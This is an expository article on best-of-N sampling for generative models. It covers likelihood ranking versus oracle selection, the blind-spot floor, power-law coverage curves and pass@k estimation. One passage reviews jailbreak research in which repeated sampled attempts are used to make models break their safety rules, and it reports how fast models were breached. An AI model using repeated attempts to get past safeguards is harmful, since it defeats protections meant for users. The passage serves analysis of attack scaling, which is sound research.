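# Can Best-of-N Sampling Remove a Generator's Rare Failures? Likelihood Ranking and Oracle Selection Compared

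## What are rare failures, and how is best-of-N meant to remove them?

Best-of-N sampling improves the results of a trained generative model without further training. The model produces N candidate outputs for the same input, a scoring rule rates each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring candidate. Engineers use it for text, computer code, speech and formal proofs, often to improve reliability. A model may handle an input well nineteen times out of twenty and fail once. If something can recognise the bad output, replacing it takes only another sample. Whether this works depends on the source of the failures and on the scoring rule.

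Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so the model is called a frozen generator, or a frozen policy in robotics and reinforcement learning.

### From probabilities to an output

Most of the generators at issue are autoregressive. They build an output y for an input x one element at a time, and the probability of each new element depends on the input and on the elements already in place. The elements, or tokens, may be pieces of words or short slices of encoded sound. The probability of a complete output of T tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way:

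p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|y₁, x) × … × p(y_T|y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many ways to choose an output using these probabilities.

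Sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a complete output y occurs with probability p(y|x). Dividing the logits by a temperature τ before normalisation adjusts the randomness. If two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and roughly 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the more likely token approaches 1. This limit is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step and produces the greedy output. Beam search keeps K partial outputs, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the K most probable extensions, so it can find a more probable output that starts with a less probable token.

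The mode, or maximum-likelihood output, is the complete output with the highest probability. It can differ from the greedy output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, A has two equally likely continuations, and B has one continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and finishes with an output of probability 0.30, while the best output starting with B has probability 0.36. How often this happens in trained models is an empirical question. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, point out that greedy decoding has no formal guarantee of finding the mode, and that there are usually too many possible outputs to search for it directly. Missing the mode is a search error, while a mode that is a bad output is a model error, and better search only makes the decoder more likely to return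 it.

### The algorithm and its three slots

Best-of-N sits on top of all this and treats the generator as a component:

1. A proposer draws N candidates for the input x.
2. A scorer v assigns a number v(x, y) to each candidate y.
3. A choice rule returns the candidate with the largest number.

Any procedure that yields a list of candidates can serve as the proposer, including temperature sampling and beam search, and the compute needed for generation grows in proportion to N. Greedy decoding is useless because N greedy runs on one input give N copies of the same output. The proposer needs some variety, and the right amount depends on N. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 679-million-parameter version of the programming model Codex produced the most correct programs from a single draw at a temperature of 0.2. When any one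 of 100 draws could count as the solution, the best temperature was 0.8. A higher temperature makes each individual draw worse but the pool more useful, provided that the scorer can find the good candidate in it.

Some related methods change the final selection step, for instance by returning the answer that most candidates agree on. Likelihood ranking and oracle selection differ in how they score the candidates.

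### Two scorers: likelihood and an oracle

Likelihood-ranked selection uses the generator's own probability as the score. Since a product of hundreds of numbers below one is awkwardly small, programs work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log p(y|x) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|y₁, x) + … + log p(y_T|y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

This total is biased toward short outputs, because every further token adds a negative term or, at best, zero. The usual correction divides the total by T to give the average log-probability per token. The two scores can rank outputs differently. A five-token output whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total of about −3.5 and an average of about −0.69, while a twenty-token output whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a total of about −4.5 and an average of about −0.22. The short output ranks higher by total, and the long one ranks higher by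 average. On Codex samples, Chen and colleagues found that ranking by the average beat picking at random, while ranking by the total could do slightly worse than random.

OpenAI has offered the per-token version commercially. *Create completion*, a reference page for its older text-completion interface, describes a best_of setting that generates up to 20 completions and returns the one with the highest log-probability per token.

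Likelihood ranking is attractive because it takes almost no extra computation. The generator has already computed the probabilities, and the method needs no second model or correct answer. It assumes that a failed draw took an improbable token somewhere and will therefore rank low. That assumption is reasonable, but probability theory doesn't guarantee it, because failures can be rare as a group while one particular failure is more probable than any one good output. In speech generation, for example, the many acceptable ways to speak a sentence share the probability between them, while there are only a few ways to produce silence.

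An oracle, by contrast, measures the true quality of a candidate without error. The word covers two quite different situations.

A deployable oracle can check candidates before anyone knows the answer. The clearest example is a proof checker, a program that verifies whether each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones. It needs only the statement and the candidate proof, so a system can sample proofs until one passes and return that one with confidence.

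A hindsight oracle needs the reference answer or the final outcome. Speech recognition researchers have long used one to calculate oracle word error rate. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. *Myovox* (2026), a study of recognising speech from facial muscle signals, defines the oracle version as the rate that would result if a perfect judge always picked the best candidate in the pool. It reports an oracle rate of 9.30%, against 18.53% for the working system. The oracle system cannot be deployed because its judge needs a correct transcript, but its error rate is still useful as a limit, since no reranker of the same candidates can achieve a lower rate.

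If unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for a piece of code, exist before the program does, a system can run them on every candidate. But selecting with the hidden tests that a benchmark holds back for grading relies on hindsight. Chen and colleagues mention code autocompletion as a case where tests typically don't exist at all. Tests are also an imperfect oracle, since a program can pass all of them and still be wrong.

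Two measures describe what a perfect scorer could achieve. Coverage is the share of inputs for which at least one of the N candidates is acceptable. The oracle gap is the difference in quality between the greedy output and the best of the N candidates, which is the most that perfect selection could add.

### From N-best lists to inference-time computation

Choosing among candidates is much older than large language models. Speech recognisers of the 1980s had to combine acoustic evidence with grammar and meaning, and a search that used all of it at every step took a great deal of computation. In 1989, *The N-Best Algorithm*, by Chow and Schwartz, proposed splitting the work. Knowledge sources that were powerful but needed little computation would produce a list of the N most likely sentences, and the more demanding sources would then rescore that list. In the paper's sample output, the correct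 command, "Set chart switch resolution to high", ranked fifth, and the top entry began "Set charts which". With a simple statistical grammar, the correct sentence had an average rank of 1.8 over 215 test sentences and was among the first 24 for 99% of them. Without any grammar, it was missing from a list of 100 about a fifth of the time. Chow and Schwartz stated explicitly that the method is practical only if the list contains the correct sentence.

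Researchers in parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure, adopted the idea around 2000. *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins and Koo, 2005), which extends an earlier version by Collins, used a second model to reorder an existing parser's candidates. The second model combined the first parser's log-likelihood with 500,000 other features of the candidate trees, and accuracy on the standard F-measure rose from 88.2% to 89.75%. *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking* (Charniak and Johnson, 2005) improved the lists of 50 parses that such a reranker receives. In machine translation, *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (Shen, Sarkar and Och, 2004) trained rerankers on a baseline system's ranked lists, and *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues) combined many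 features into one score for picking a translation.

The second stage in these systems used information that the first stage lacked. Likelihood-ranked best-of-N descends from them, but its scorer adds no information beyond what the generator has already computed.

With language models, the second stage became a learned model. Welleck and colleagues describe verifiers, which estimate the probability that a solution to a mathematical problem is correct, and reward models, which estimate how much people would like a response. Either can serve as the scorer in best-of-N. This made the method a standard way of using computation at inference time, when the model runs rather than when it trains. For example, in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had the small model GPT-5.4 nano attempt 500 software-repair tasks. With one attempt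 per task, it solved 67.0%. With eight attempts per task and a selector built from language-model judgments, it solved 76.4%. A hindsight oracle choosing from the same eight attempts would have reached 79.0%.

### Failures of the draw and failures of the input

Let the success probability q(x) be the chance that a single draw for input x is acceptable. A model's average failure rate is the average of 1 − q(x) over the inputs it receives. The same average can result from two very different conditions.

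Speech synthesis shows both kinds of failure. Many current systems are autoregressive generators whose tokens encode sound. *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) describes how such systems sometimes fall silent or stop early on a sentence that they can otherwise speak well. This is a draw-level failure, because other draws for the same input are good. The same systems also get words like "otorhinolaryngologist" wrong on almost every attempt, which is an input-level failure. Failures of this kind affect nearly every draw, but only for a few inputs.

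Researchers already treat the two problems separately. *Self-Distilled Pronunciation and Accent Control for Neural Text-to-Speech*, a 2026 study of Japanese speech synthesis, applies a guard that throws out silent, repetitive or runaway recordings before scoring. It then measures whether 319 rare words are read correctly. Without the guard, a silent recording would count as a misreading, and the error rate would combine both problems.

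An average failure rate can completely hide this difference. Suppose two synthesisers each fail 5% of the time on a set of 1,000 sentences. The first has q(x) = 0.95 for every sentence, while the second has q(x) = 1 for 950 sentences and q(x) = 0 for the other 50. A test with one draw per sentence finds about 50 failures in either case. If a perfect oracle chooses between two draws, the first synthesiser fails only when both are bad, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or for about two or three sentences in the thousand. The second still fails on the same 50 sentences, even with a hundred draws.

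Greedy decoding can also make a failure look like a property of the input. It is deterministic, so if it fails on a sentence, it will fail again on every rerun, even though sampling might produce a good output for that sentence on the second attempt. Whether best-of-N can remove the failure depends on the distribution of sampled outputs for that input, and one deterministic output reveals very little about that distribution.

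Real generators fall between the two synthesisers, with success probabilities spread over the whole range. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems on which a single Codex sample passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Failure on the first two plainly depends on which sample is drawn. For the third, the type of failure depends on the number of samples. Eight independent samples would include a correct program about 4% of the time, so a user limited to eight faces what is in practice an input-level failure, while a thousand samples would almost always include a correct program.

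## How much can more samples do if the selector never errs?

A perfect selector returns a bad output only when every candidate in the pool is bad. If the N draws for an input x are independent and each one is acceptable with probability q(x), this happens with probability

(1 − q(x))^N

If a single draw succeeds on input x with probability q(x), each further draw multiplies the failure probability by 1 − q(x), so it falls exponentially. Each draw divides it by 20 when q = 0.95 but reduces it by only 1% when q = 0.01. Reaching a target failure probability δ takes ln δ / ln(1 − q) draws, rounded up, which is about 3/q for a 95% chance of at least one success when q is small. The hardest of the three Codex problems, with q = 0.005, would take 598 draws to reach that chance.

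For a whole test set, the failure rate under perfect selection is the average of these probabilities:

F(N) = average over x of (1 − q(x))^N

Expected coverage is 1 − F(N), which is the same as pass@k in programming benchmarks, where k is the number of draws. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prefer "average success rate", because "coverage" suggests that each problem is either solvable with k draws or not. But an input with q = 0.01 may yield a success in one batch of 100 draws and none in the next.

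As N grows, the term for an input shrinks to zero if q > 0, however small q is, and stays at 1 if q = 0. The failure rate therefore tends to the share of inputs with q = 0.

### Three test sets that start near 5%

The two speech synthesisers described earlier both fail on 5% of single draws, one with q = 0.95 for every sentence and the other with q = 0 for 50 sentences in 1,000. The table gives the failure rate that remains under a perfect selector for both synthesisers and for a test set in which 950 inputs always succeed and 50 have q = 0.01.

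| Draws per input | All inputs at q = 0.95 | 50 inputs at q = 0 | 50 inputs at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4.95% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 5% | 4.80% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 5% | 1.83% |
| 299 | effectively 0 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 5% | 0.0002% |

When every input has q = 0.95, four draws leave about 6 failures in a million. In the test set with 50 inputs at q = 0.01, ten draws still leave a 4.5% failure rate. For small N, this set is hard to distinguish from the one with 50 inputs at q = 0, where the failure rate stays at 5% for any N. Each of the 50 inputs at q = 0.01 needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of at least one success, and about 685 draws each for a 95% chance that all 50 succeed. Reducing the failure rate to 6 in a million takes 895 draws per input.

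A deployable oracle lets the system stop at the first acceptable candidate, so at q = 0.95 it needs an average of only 1.05 draws per input. But with a cap of 299 draws, the system would use 14,950 draws on the 50 inputs with q = 0 without finding an acceptable candidate, compared with 950 draws on all the others.

Measured pools look much more like the mixed test sets than the uniform one. In the software-repair experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, a random pick from GPT-5.4 nano's eight attempts solved 68.4% of the tasks on average. (The 67.0% given earlier comes from a separate single run.) If every task had q = 0.684, all eight attempts would fail on about 0.01% of tasks, but in the experiment they all failed on 21.0%.

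The same study drew eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for each of the 1,319 mathematics problems in GSM-Plus. The failure rate under perfect selection was 50.9% with one draw, 36.4% with two, 25.0% with four and 16.4% with eight. Raising the average one-draw failure rate to the eighth power, which treats q as 0.491 for every problem, would have predicted 0.45% after eight draws. More sampling helped, but far less than this calculation suggests. The calculation is always too optimistic when q varies between inputs, because the inputs still unsolved after the early draws are mostly those with a low q.

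### The blind-spot floor

Sunkaraneni and colleagues state the limiting result as a lemma, in a form slightly more general than the one above. Let Z stand for everything that the draws for one request have in common, including the input. Given Z, the draws are independent and each succeeds with probability q(Z). The chance that all N fail is

E[(1 − q(Z))^N] = B + R(N)

where E denotes the average over Z. B is the probability that q(Z) = 0, which they call the blind-spot floor, and R(N) is the contribution from cases with q(Z) > 0. The proof splits the average into these two parts. Where q(Z) = 0, the term equals 1 for every N, so this part contributes exactly B. Where q(Z) > 0, the term shrinks to zero and never exceeds 1. The dominated convergence theorem, a standard result on limits of averages, then gives R(N) → 0.

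The smallest nonzero success probabilities determine how fast R(N) goes to zero. If every nonzero q is at least some τ > 0, then R(N) is at most e^(−τN), and the failure rate falls exponentially towards the floor. The 50 inputs with q = 0.01 are an example, with τ = 0.01.

For a language model, q is rarely exactly 0. Converting logits into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite output has some chance of appearing. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that gives every sequence a nonzero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. But q can still be 0, because many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling, some limit output length, and some inputs have no output that the scorer would accept.

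The distinction matters less in practice. If a correct answer requires a token to which the model gives probability 10⁻⁹, then q is at most 10⁻⁹, and a 95% chance of a success takes at least about three billion draws. For any practical N, inputs with q far below 1/N count toward the floor. One possible reason a model puts so little probability on every good output is that its internal representation lacks what the task needs.

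The lemma also limits what one can conclude from a flat curve. On the software-repair tasks, doubling the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 79.0% to 79.2%, which is one more task out of 500. Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that the remaining 20.8% is only an upper bound on the true floor, because the failure rate at a finite N still includes R(N). A group of unsolved tasks with q = 0.001 would produce much the same plateau at 16 attempts, but most of them would be solved by 5,000.

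Drawing from several generators can lower the floor, but only if one of them has a chance on inputs where the others have none. The floor is then the share of inputs on which every generator has q = 0. On the same 500 software tasks, four generators in the study had average single-attempt success rates ranging from 53.8% to 68.4%, but their coverage at eight attempts ranged only from 74.8% to 79.2%. Much of the weaker generators' disadvantage therefore came from failed attempts on tasks they could solve in other attempts. Whether a mixture would do better than the best single generator depends on whether all four fail on the same tasks, which can't be determined from these totals.

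### How exponential decay turns into a power law

The three test sets are artificial because q takes only one or two values. Usually q varies continuously, and some inputs have a success probability just above zero. The failure rate of the whole set then falls much more slowly than that of any single input.

A convenient model for the spread is the Beta distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1). The parameter a controls how much of the distribution lies near zero, and a smaller a puts more there. Multiplying the density by (1 − q)^N simply replaces b with b + N, so the average has an exact form:

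F(N) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large N, the failure rate is approximately a constant times N^(−a). This is a power law, so multiplying N by k divides the failure rate by about k^a.

After N draws, an input has almost certainly produced a success if its q is well above 1/N, and almost certainly has not if its q is well below 1/N. The remaining failure rate is therefore roughly the share of inputs with q below 1/N. Under a Beta distribution that share is proportional to (1/N)^a, which gives the power law. The failure probability on each input still falls exponentially with N, but as N grows the average depends on ever harder inputs.

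When a = 0.5 and b is chosen so that the failure rate with one draw is again 5%, most inputs have q near 1, and about one in 200 has q below 0.01. The failure rate is 2.3% with four draws, 0.45% with 100 and 0.045% with 10,000. Each halving takes about four times as many draws. With a = 1 and the same 5% failure rate on one draw, F(N) is exactly 1/(19N + 1), which gives 1.3% with four draws and 0.05% with 100. An engineer therefore cannot tell which curve to expect from the average failure rate on one draw.

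Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general rule that includes the Beta distribution as a special case. If the density of q near zero behaves like C × q^(a−1), the failure rate behaves like C × Γ(a) × N^(−a) for large N, whatever shape the distribution has elsewhere. They also prove that, under mild regularity conditions, a power law in the limit of large N implies a density of this form near zero. One condition is that no positive fraction of inputs has q exactly equal to 0. If some fraction does, the failure rate falls towards the floor, and a pure power law no longer fits once the floor becomes noticeable.

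### Repeated sampling on language models

Most of the data behind this theory come from Brown and colleagues, who sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from language models current in 2024 or earlier. Those models are long out of date, but few studies have drawn so many samples per problem, and the shape of the curves is still useful.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% to 57% on 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Software tests can identify the passing attempts, so the gain was close to usable, although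 the tests for 11.3% of the tasks gave inconsistent results on repeated runs.

Sampling several times from a weak model could also be cheaper than sampling once from a strong one. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39. With a fixed amount of computation, the better model size depended on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

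Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with the formula c ≈ exp(αN^β), where c is coverage and α and β are negative constants. The formula fit most combinations of model and task well, with some clear exceptions, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs. They did not propose a mechanism for it. Schaeffer and colleagues found the formula puzzling because each problem on its own should improve exponentially. They confirmed on the same Pythia data that each problem does, and traced the slower aggregate curve to a small fraction of problems with an extremely low q.

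The fitted exponents on the MATH problems run from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). These exponents describe the negative logarithm of coverage, which the formula above makes proportional to N^β. When coverage is near 100%, this logarithm almost equals the failure rate F, because −ln(1 − F) ≈ F for small F. At 2% coverage, however, the failure rate is 0.98 and the negative logarithm is 3.9. Halving the negative logarithm takes about 6.5 times as many draws at an exponent of 0.370, and about 36 times as many at 0.194.

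These exponents are best read as a summary of the measured range, because the theorem concerns the limit of large N and the small Pythia models were still far from full coverage at 10,000 draws. At that point, the fitted curves imply coverage of only about 26% for Pythia-70M and about 61% for Pythia-160M, whose measured coverage was 57%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives clearer evidence about the region where failures are already rare. Its coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 draws to 98.44% with 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in sampling cut the failure rate by a factor of 11, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.5.

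A power law is also not inevitable. Schaeffer and colleagues examined jailbreaking data from Hughes and colleagues, where each draw is a new attempt to get a model to break its safety rules and a "success" is a breach. Most models followed a power law. Llama 3 8B Instruct was breached faster than any power law would predict, and every prompt succeeded against it within the sampling budget. No group of prompts had a tiny q that would slow the average down.

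It is an open question why so many test sets have the right density near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and that researchers tend to notice and publish tidy patterns. If either explanation is correct, the exponent depends partly on the benchmark and may be different for the requests a deployed system receives.

Neither the formula nor the theorem can reveal a floor on failures. The fitted formula tends to 100% coverage as N grows, whatever the data. Yet every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 samples per problem, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to a lack of code in the training data. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced the reference answer to one of 128 school mathematics problems, but the benchmark's answer to that problem turned out to be wrong. A measured floor can therefore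 come from the scorer as well as the generator.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of draws

An evaluator can't observe q directly, so they estimate it by drawing n outputs for an input and counting the c acceptable ones. The obvious estimate of the chance of at least one success in k draws, where k is at most n, is 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This estimate is too low on average, because underestimating q raises the estimated failure probability more than overestimating q by the same amount lowers it.

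Chen and colleagues introduced an unbiased alternative in the Codex study, and both repeated-sampling papers use it:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the share of all groups of k draws that contain no success. Suppose an evaluator wants pass@2 and draws four programs, one of which passes. The four programs form six pairs, three of which contain the passing program, so the estimate is 0.5. The obvious formula, which substitutes the observed pass rate of 0.25 for q in 1 − (1 − q)^k, gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. The counting estimate is unbiased because each group of k independent draws has probability (1 − q)^k of containing no success, so the expected share of such groups is also (1 − q)^k.

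Averaging the estimates over all inputs gives an estimate of coverage. Binomial coefficients become enormous when n is in the thousands, so programs compute the fraction as the product of 1 − k/i for every i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, this is the single factor 1 − 2/4.

The estimator only works for k up to n, and it gives an input with no successes a score of zero at every such k, whether its q is 0 or one in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues try to forecast coverage at larger k by fitting a distribution to the measured success rates and calculating coverage from it. For inputs whose q is too small to measure, they use only the number of such inputs and infer the spread of their q values from the fitted distribution. On synthetic data with a known power law, the relative error in the exponent was about ten times smaller than with a direct fit to the coverage curve. But the distributions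 they fit put no probability mass at q = 0, so the forecast always approaches full coverage as k grows. The method can estimate how fast the failure rate falls if it has no floor, but it cannot test whether a floor exists. When n draws produce no successes, a confidence limit can show how large q could plausibly be.

### What independence requires

The formula (1 − q)^N assumes that the draws for an input are independent and that q is the same for each. Repeatedly sampling from a frozen generator with the same prompt and settings but fresh random numbers, as Brown and colleagues did, satisfies both conditions. Beam search does not, because it keeps or drops each candidate based on how its score compares with the others, and the candidates often share most of their tokens.

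The jailbreaking data show a subtler violation. Hughes and colleagues sampled in batches of 60 and stopped once an attempt succeeded or the total reached 10,000. Stopping at a success distorts the measured rate. For example, if an evaluator draws one sample at a time, stops at the first success and divides one by the number of draws, the estimate for an input with q = 0.5 averages 0.69. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that "independent attempts" is not fully correct for these data. They consider the effect secondary, and it does not affect their theorems, but they suspect it explains why their two ways of estimating the exponent agree less well on jailbreaking than on mathematics.

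Draws can also share something that varies from one request to the next. Suppose a speech synthesiser imitates a voice from a reference recording, which is chosen at random for each request and used for all N candidates. If 5% of the recordings are so noisy that every draw fails, and draws from the rest always succeed, the failure rate is 5% whether N is 1 or 100. Choosing a new recording for each candidate would cut it to 0.05^N. In the lemma's terms, the recording is part of Z. The blind spot comes from the recording, not the sentence, so repeating the request would probably work.

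Dependence between draws can also help. A system might show the generator its failed attempts along with the error messages, or steer each new draw away from the previous ones. Brown and colleagues suggest both feedback and more varied sampling as improvements on their isolated attempts. Either one changes q from draw to draw, so such a system could exceed the coverage measured with independent draws.

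## What does ranking by likelihood select as the number of samples grows?

Likelihood ranking succeeds only if the most probable candidate in the pool is acceptable, whereas a perfect selector succeeds if any candidate is. As N grows, the most probable candidate is more often the mode, the generator's single most likely output, whether or not that output is acceptable.

### Why the selection converges on the mode

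Suppose that one output y* is more probable than every other output for the input x, and let p_mode be its probability. By the same calculation as for acceptable outputs, a pool of N independent draws contains y* with probability

1 − (1 − p_mode)^N

The ranking returns y* if and only if y* is in the pool, because y* has the highest possible score. The formula is therefore the exact probability that the ranking returns the mode, and it tends to 1 as N grows. Zenn and Geiping (2026) state the same limit in *When are likely answers right?*. When p_mode is small, a 95% chance of returning the mode takes about 3/p_mode draws.

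If the greedy output is the mode, no candidate can score higher than it. Drawing more samples then only makes it more likely that ranking selects that same output. A small pool may miss the mode, so that ranking selects something else, but this improves quality only if the mode was a poor output.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that greedy decoding always finds the mode when p_mode exceeds 1/2. The mode's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so each of them is at least p_mode. A token with a probability above 1/2 is the most likely one at its step, so greedy decoding picks it. When p_mode is 1/2 or below, greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find the mode. It misses it in the earlier two-token example, where the mode has probability 0.36 and the greedy output has probability 0.30.

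### A good mode with stray bad draws

If a generator gives one good output a probability of 0.80 and spreads the other 0.20 over twenty bad outputs, a single draw fails 20% of the time. With four draws, likelihood ranking fails only if all four are bad, which happens 0.16% of the time. An oracle fails in exactly the same cases. But greedy decoding returns the good output every time, with a quarter of the compute. In general, when greedy decoding finds a good mode, it removes stray failures with 1/N of the compute that best-of-N uses.

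The choice of baseline therefore matters. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with the average score of repeated samples at temperature 1. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, greedy decoding scored higher for all seven models, by 5.5 to 26.7 percentage points. The largest gap was for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 31.8% over 128 samples. Greedy decoding also scored higher for all seven on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though by only 0.7 points for GPT-4-Turbo. The exception was AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended requests, on which six of the seven models did better with sampling, usually by a small margin.

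The experiment shows that a single random sample can be a weak baseline. If likelihood-ranked best-of-N beats a single random sample by 20 points on a programming benchmark, greedy decoding might have achieved the same gain in one pass. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment doesn't show that their greedy outputs were modes.

### A bad mode

Now suppose that one bad output has probability 0.30 and seven good outputs have probability 0.10 each. A single draw is acceptable 70% of the time, but the most probable output is the bad one. Likelihood ranking therefore fails whenever the bad output appears in the pool, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N. An oracle fails only when every draw is the bad output, which happens with probability 0.3^N.

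| Draws | Likelihood ranking fails | Oracle fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 99.7% | effectively 0 |

The candidates are the same in both columns. With 16 draws, the pool almost always contains several good outputs, but likelihood ranking almost always selects the bad one. The good outputs together have 70% of the probability, but the ranking compares outputs individually, so their combined probability doesn't affect the selection.

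Whether greedy decoding returns the bad output here depends on how the outputs divide into tokens. If each output is a single token, it always does. But suppose a speech synthesiser begins with a silence token with probability 0.30 and with a token that starts the sentence with probability 0.70, and the seven good recordings differ only in later tokens. Greedy decoding then starts the sentence and returns a good recording, while likelihood ranking converges on silence, the most likely single output.

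Tests with small N can also miss a bad mode, because the failure rate can fall at first and make more sampling look helpful. Suppose one bad output has probability 0.01, a hundred good outputs have probability 0.007 each, and 2,900 other bad outputs have probability 0.0001 each. Likelihood ranking fails if the bad mode is in the pool or if all the draws come from the 2,900 other bad outputs, so the failure rate is 1 − 0.99^N + 0.29^N. It falls from 30% with one draw to 4.6% with four, then rises to 15% with 16 and 63% with 100.

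### No dominant output

Sampling can seldom find the mode when outputs are long. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the example of a generator whose most likely token has probability 0.45 at every step. After 100 steps, the path made of these tokens has probability 0.45^100, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. That path is still the mode in this example, but no realistic pool of samples will contain it.

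If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 90. Ranking 16 sequences by likelihood selects the one with the most heads, which has about 95 on average. It would take about 113,000 sequences to have a 95% chance of getting one that is all heads. The convergence result therefore holds here but matters little in practice, since best-of-16 only shifts the selection towards the more probable end of the typical range.

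If a group of the most probable outputs holds a share m of the probability, the candidate selected from N samples belongs to that group with probability 1 − (1 − m)^N, because any sampled member of the group outranks every sample outside it. With 16 draws, the selection falls in the top 17% of the probability about 95% of the time. With 100 draws, it falls in the top 3% equally often. Whether this helps depends on the quality of the outputs in that top range, and hardly at all on the mode.

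Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how the quality of generated text varies with its likelihood. They took continuations of short text passages from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 of them. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. Some of the least likely continuations were nonsense, while the most likely ones tended to repeat themselves. For one prompt about an American football team, a continuation with a log-likelihood of −74 was reasonable, but one at −14 soon began copying the prompt word for word. They call this decline in quality at high likelihood the "likelihood trap".

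Every continuation had exactly 30 tokens, so a preference for short outputs can't explain the result. For the same reason, dividing by length wouldn't have changed the ranking.

Fewer than 0.5% of samples lay above the turning point. If the share were 0.5%, a pool of 16 would contain at least one such sample about 8% of the time, a pool of 100 about 39%, and a pool of 1,000 more than 99%. Likelihood ranking could therefore improve this model's text at small N and worsen it at large N, much as in the example with the hidden bad mode. The model is old and small, and people were rating open-ended prose, so the turning point is weak evidence about current models solving problems with definite answers.

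### Length-averaged scores and other temperatures

The convergence argument works for any score, so if one possible output has the highest score, best-of-N converges on it. When the score is average log-probability per token, that output may be much less probable than the mode. If the five-token and twenty-token outputs compared earlier are the two leading candidates, ranking by total log-probability converges on the short one, while ranking by average converges on the long one. The long output has a probability of 0.0115, so it takes about 260 draws to have a 95% chance of sampling it at least once.

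When candidates are ranked by average log-likelihood per token instead of total log-likelihood, one can outscore the greedy output even if greedy decoding finds the mode. That candidate may be better or worse than the greedy output. Averaging helps when short, incomplete answers have the highest totals. It can also favour loops, because once a generator starts repeating a phrase with high confidence, each repetition raises the average.

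Huang and colleagues observed the bias towards short answers with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, where ranking by total likelihood became less accurate as N grew because it favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning. Across their tests, length-averaged scores generally gave larger improvements than totals. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that ranking a fixed pool by the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, beat ranking by log-likelihood in all twelve comparisons, though by modest margins.

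Changing the temperature of the proposals affects how often each output enters the pool. If the scorer still uses the original probabilities, the limit stays the same, because a temperature above zero leaves every output possible. In the example with one bad output at 0.30, suppose each output is a single token. Drawing at temperature 2 lowers the bad output's probability to about 0.20. Likelihood ranking then fails 59% of the time with four draws instead of 76%, but it still fails 97% of the time with 16.

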